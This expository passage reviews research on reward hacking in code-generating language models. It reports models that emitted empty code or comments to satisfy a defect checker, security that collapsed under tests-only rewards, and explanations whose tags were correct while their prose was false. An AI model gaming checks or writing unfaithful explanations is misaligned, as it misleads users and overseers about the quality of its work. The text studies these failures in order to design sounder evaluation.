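Experiments on code quality show how far a proxy can move without the quality it stands for. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained models to write code that was both correct and free of certain defects. Their method, REAL, combines two rewards:

r = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_function.

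The quality reward is 1 if a program-analysis tool finds no defects and 0 otherwise. The function reward is the share of unit tests that pass, and α sets the balance between them. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

The rewards were combined because, in early experiments with the quality reward alone, the model learned to produce empty code or comments. These contain no defects for the tool to find, so they pass the same check that good code does.

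A later experiment compared the rewards on Python problems. It used MyPy to assess maintainability. MyPy looks for issues such as missing or inconsistent type annotations without running the program. The table shows the share of problems for which the model's code passed all the tests, passed MyPy, or did both.

| Model size | Reward used in training | Passes tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
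| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
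| 7 billion parameters | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the MyPy reward alone, the smaller model almost stopped solving problems, but the larger one lost only 2.5 percentage points. Optimising a proxy therefore doesn't always lead to collapse. Adding type annotations to working code may have been easy for the larger model, whereas writing code that did very little may have been easier for the smaller one.

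MyPy was both the reward and the measure of success, so the high pass rates don't show that people would find the code easier to maintain. A function with fully annotated parameters called `a`, `b` and `c` can pass MyPy and still be hard to understand.

Training on tests alone can also make a quality that the reward leaves out much worse. On a set of database tasks, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's functional pass rate from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the share of programs that passed the security check fell from 88.2% to 5.9%.

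Most studies would not detect such a side effect. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any quality other than the one targeted for improvement. Among studies of training methods, 15 of 124 did. The review also describes an effectively empty program that scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, and a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the code revisions that had passed a static analyser.

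Kadam then compared several techniques on the same models. The next table shows results for Gemma 4 31B on maintainability, which an LLM judge rated from 1 to 5, and on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with tests.

| Technique | Analyser issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating | HumanEval+ problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% |
| Best of four attempts, chosen with tests and analysers | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% |
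| Up to three revisions to remove analyser findings | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1% |
| Training on tests and analyser findings, then best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 88.3% |

The revisions removed far more analyser issues than choosing the best of four attempts, but the judge rated the revised code lower. The same happened with all four models in the main comparison. Human raters also rated the revised code slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. Training on the combined reward cut issues by about a third compared with the best of four attempts, but the judge's rating hardly changed.

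The lower HumanEval+ scores may be specific to that benchmark, because none of these techniques made a clear difference on contest problems published after the models' training. The combined reward did not lead to trivial code.

Compared with choosing the best of several attempts, 23 of 29 security techniques reduced the number of warnings from a detector, but only 6 raised the share of code that was both working and secure. Many of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

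The review's only author used language models to extract data from the studies and checked the output. The human raters were the author and colleagues at the same company. Even so, the results are consistent with the timing exploits and rubric hacking described earlier, where scores rose more than the quality they were meant to measure.

Kadam recommends measuring success with a tool the technique does not use. For example, if a reward for C3 relies on a race detector, evaluators could give experts a sample of the explanations and ask whether the class is thread-safe in the sense a reader would expect. If the reward rose but the experts' verdicts did not improve, that would suggest the model was learning to satisfy the detector.

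### Checking tags instead of sentences

A pipeline could avoid interpreting prose by asking the model to add structured tags to its explanation, such as `time: O(n^2)` or `data_race: none_observed`, and comparing them with the results of its checks. But the reader mainly relies on the prose, which can be wrong even when the tags are correct.

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to write an explanation of code along with tags for properties such as its time complexity. During training, a simple classifier was used to predict the correct tags from the model's internal activations over the explanation. They also trained the model to make this prediction easier, hoping to tie the explanation to the facts.

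By this internal measure, it worked almost perfectly. With 12 kinds of tag, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time on average. In a simpler version with three kinds, every tag the model wrote was correct.

Only about 18% of the explanations that the researchers reviewed gave the correct time complexity, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. For selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place, the tags correctly gave a time complexity of O(n²), but the accompanying text read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the time complexity as O(n).

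The researchers deliberately trained the models on code paired with explanations of other code, so their training method caused some of this failure. The experiment shows that a completely wrong explanation can accompany correct tags, and even correct information inside the model, but it doesn't show how often a model trained on matching explanations would make such errors.

It also shows why giving the classifier more influence didn't help. The classifier's part of the training changed the model's internal activations, but only the ordinary language training taught it which words to write. Weighting the classifier's part 10,000 times as heavily didn't change the quality of the prose. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 instead of an untrained one made no real difference either.

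Reinforcement learning works differently because the reward affects the probability of every word the model writes. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest using it to close the gap, though they did not test it. But if the reward depends only on the tags, an explanation with correct tags and a false sentence gets the same reward as one in which both are correct. For `PriceCache`, the model could write the correct tag `data_race: none_observed` beside a sentence claiming that threads can share the class safely. It would again be rewarded for a weaker claim than the one it made in the sentence.

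The safest approach is to test claims extracted from the sentences readers will see. If a pipeline needs tags, a program could generate the sentences from them using fixed templates, which would keep the two consistent but make the explanations rigid. Alternatively, a second model could read the explanation with the tags removed and fill them in again, and the pipeline could withhold credit if the two sets of tags differed. This would catch the wrong time complexity for selection sort, but it would miss any false statement that has no tag.
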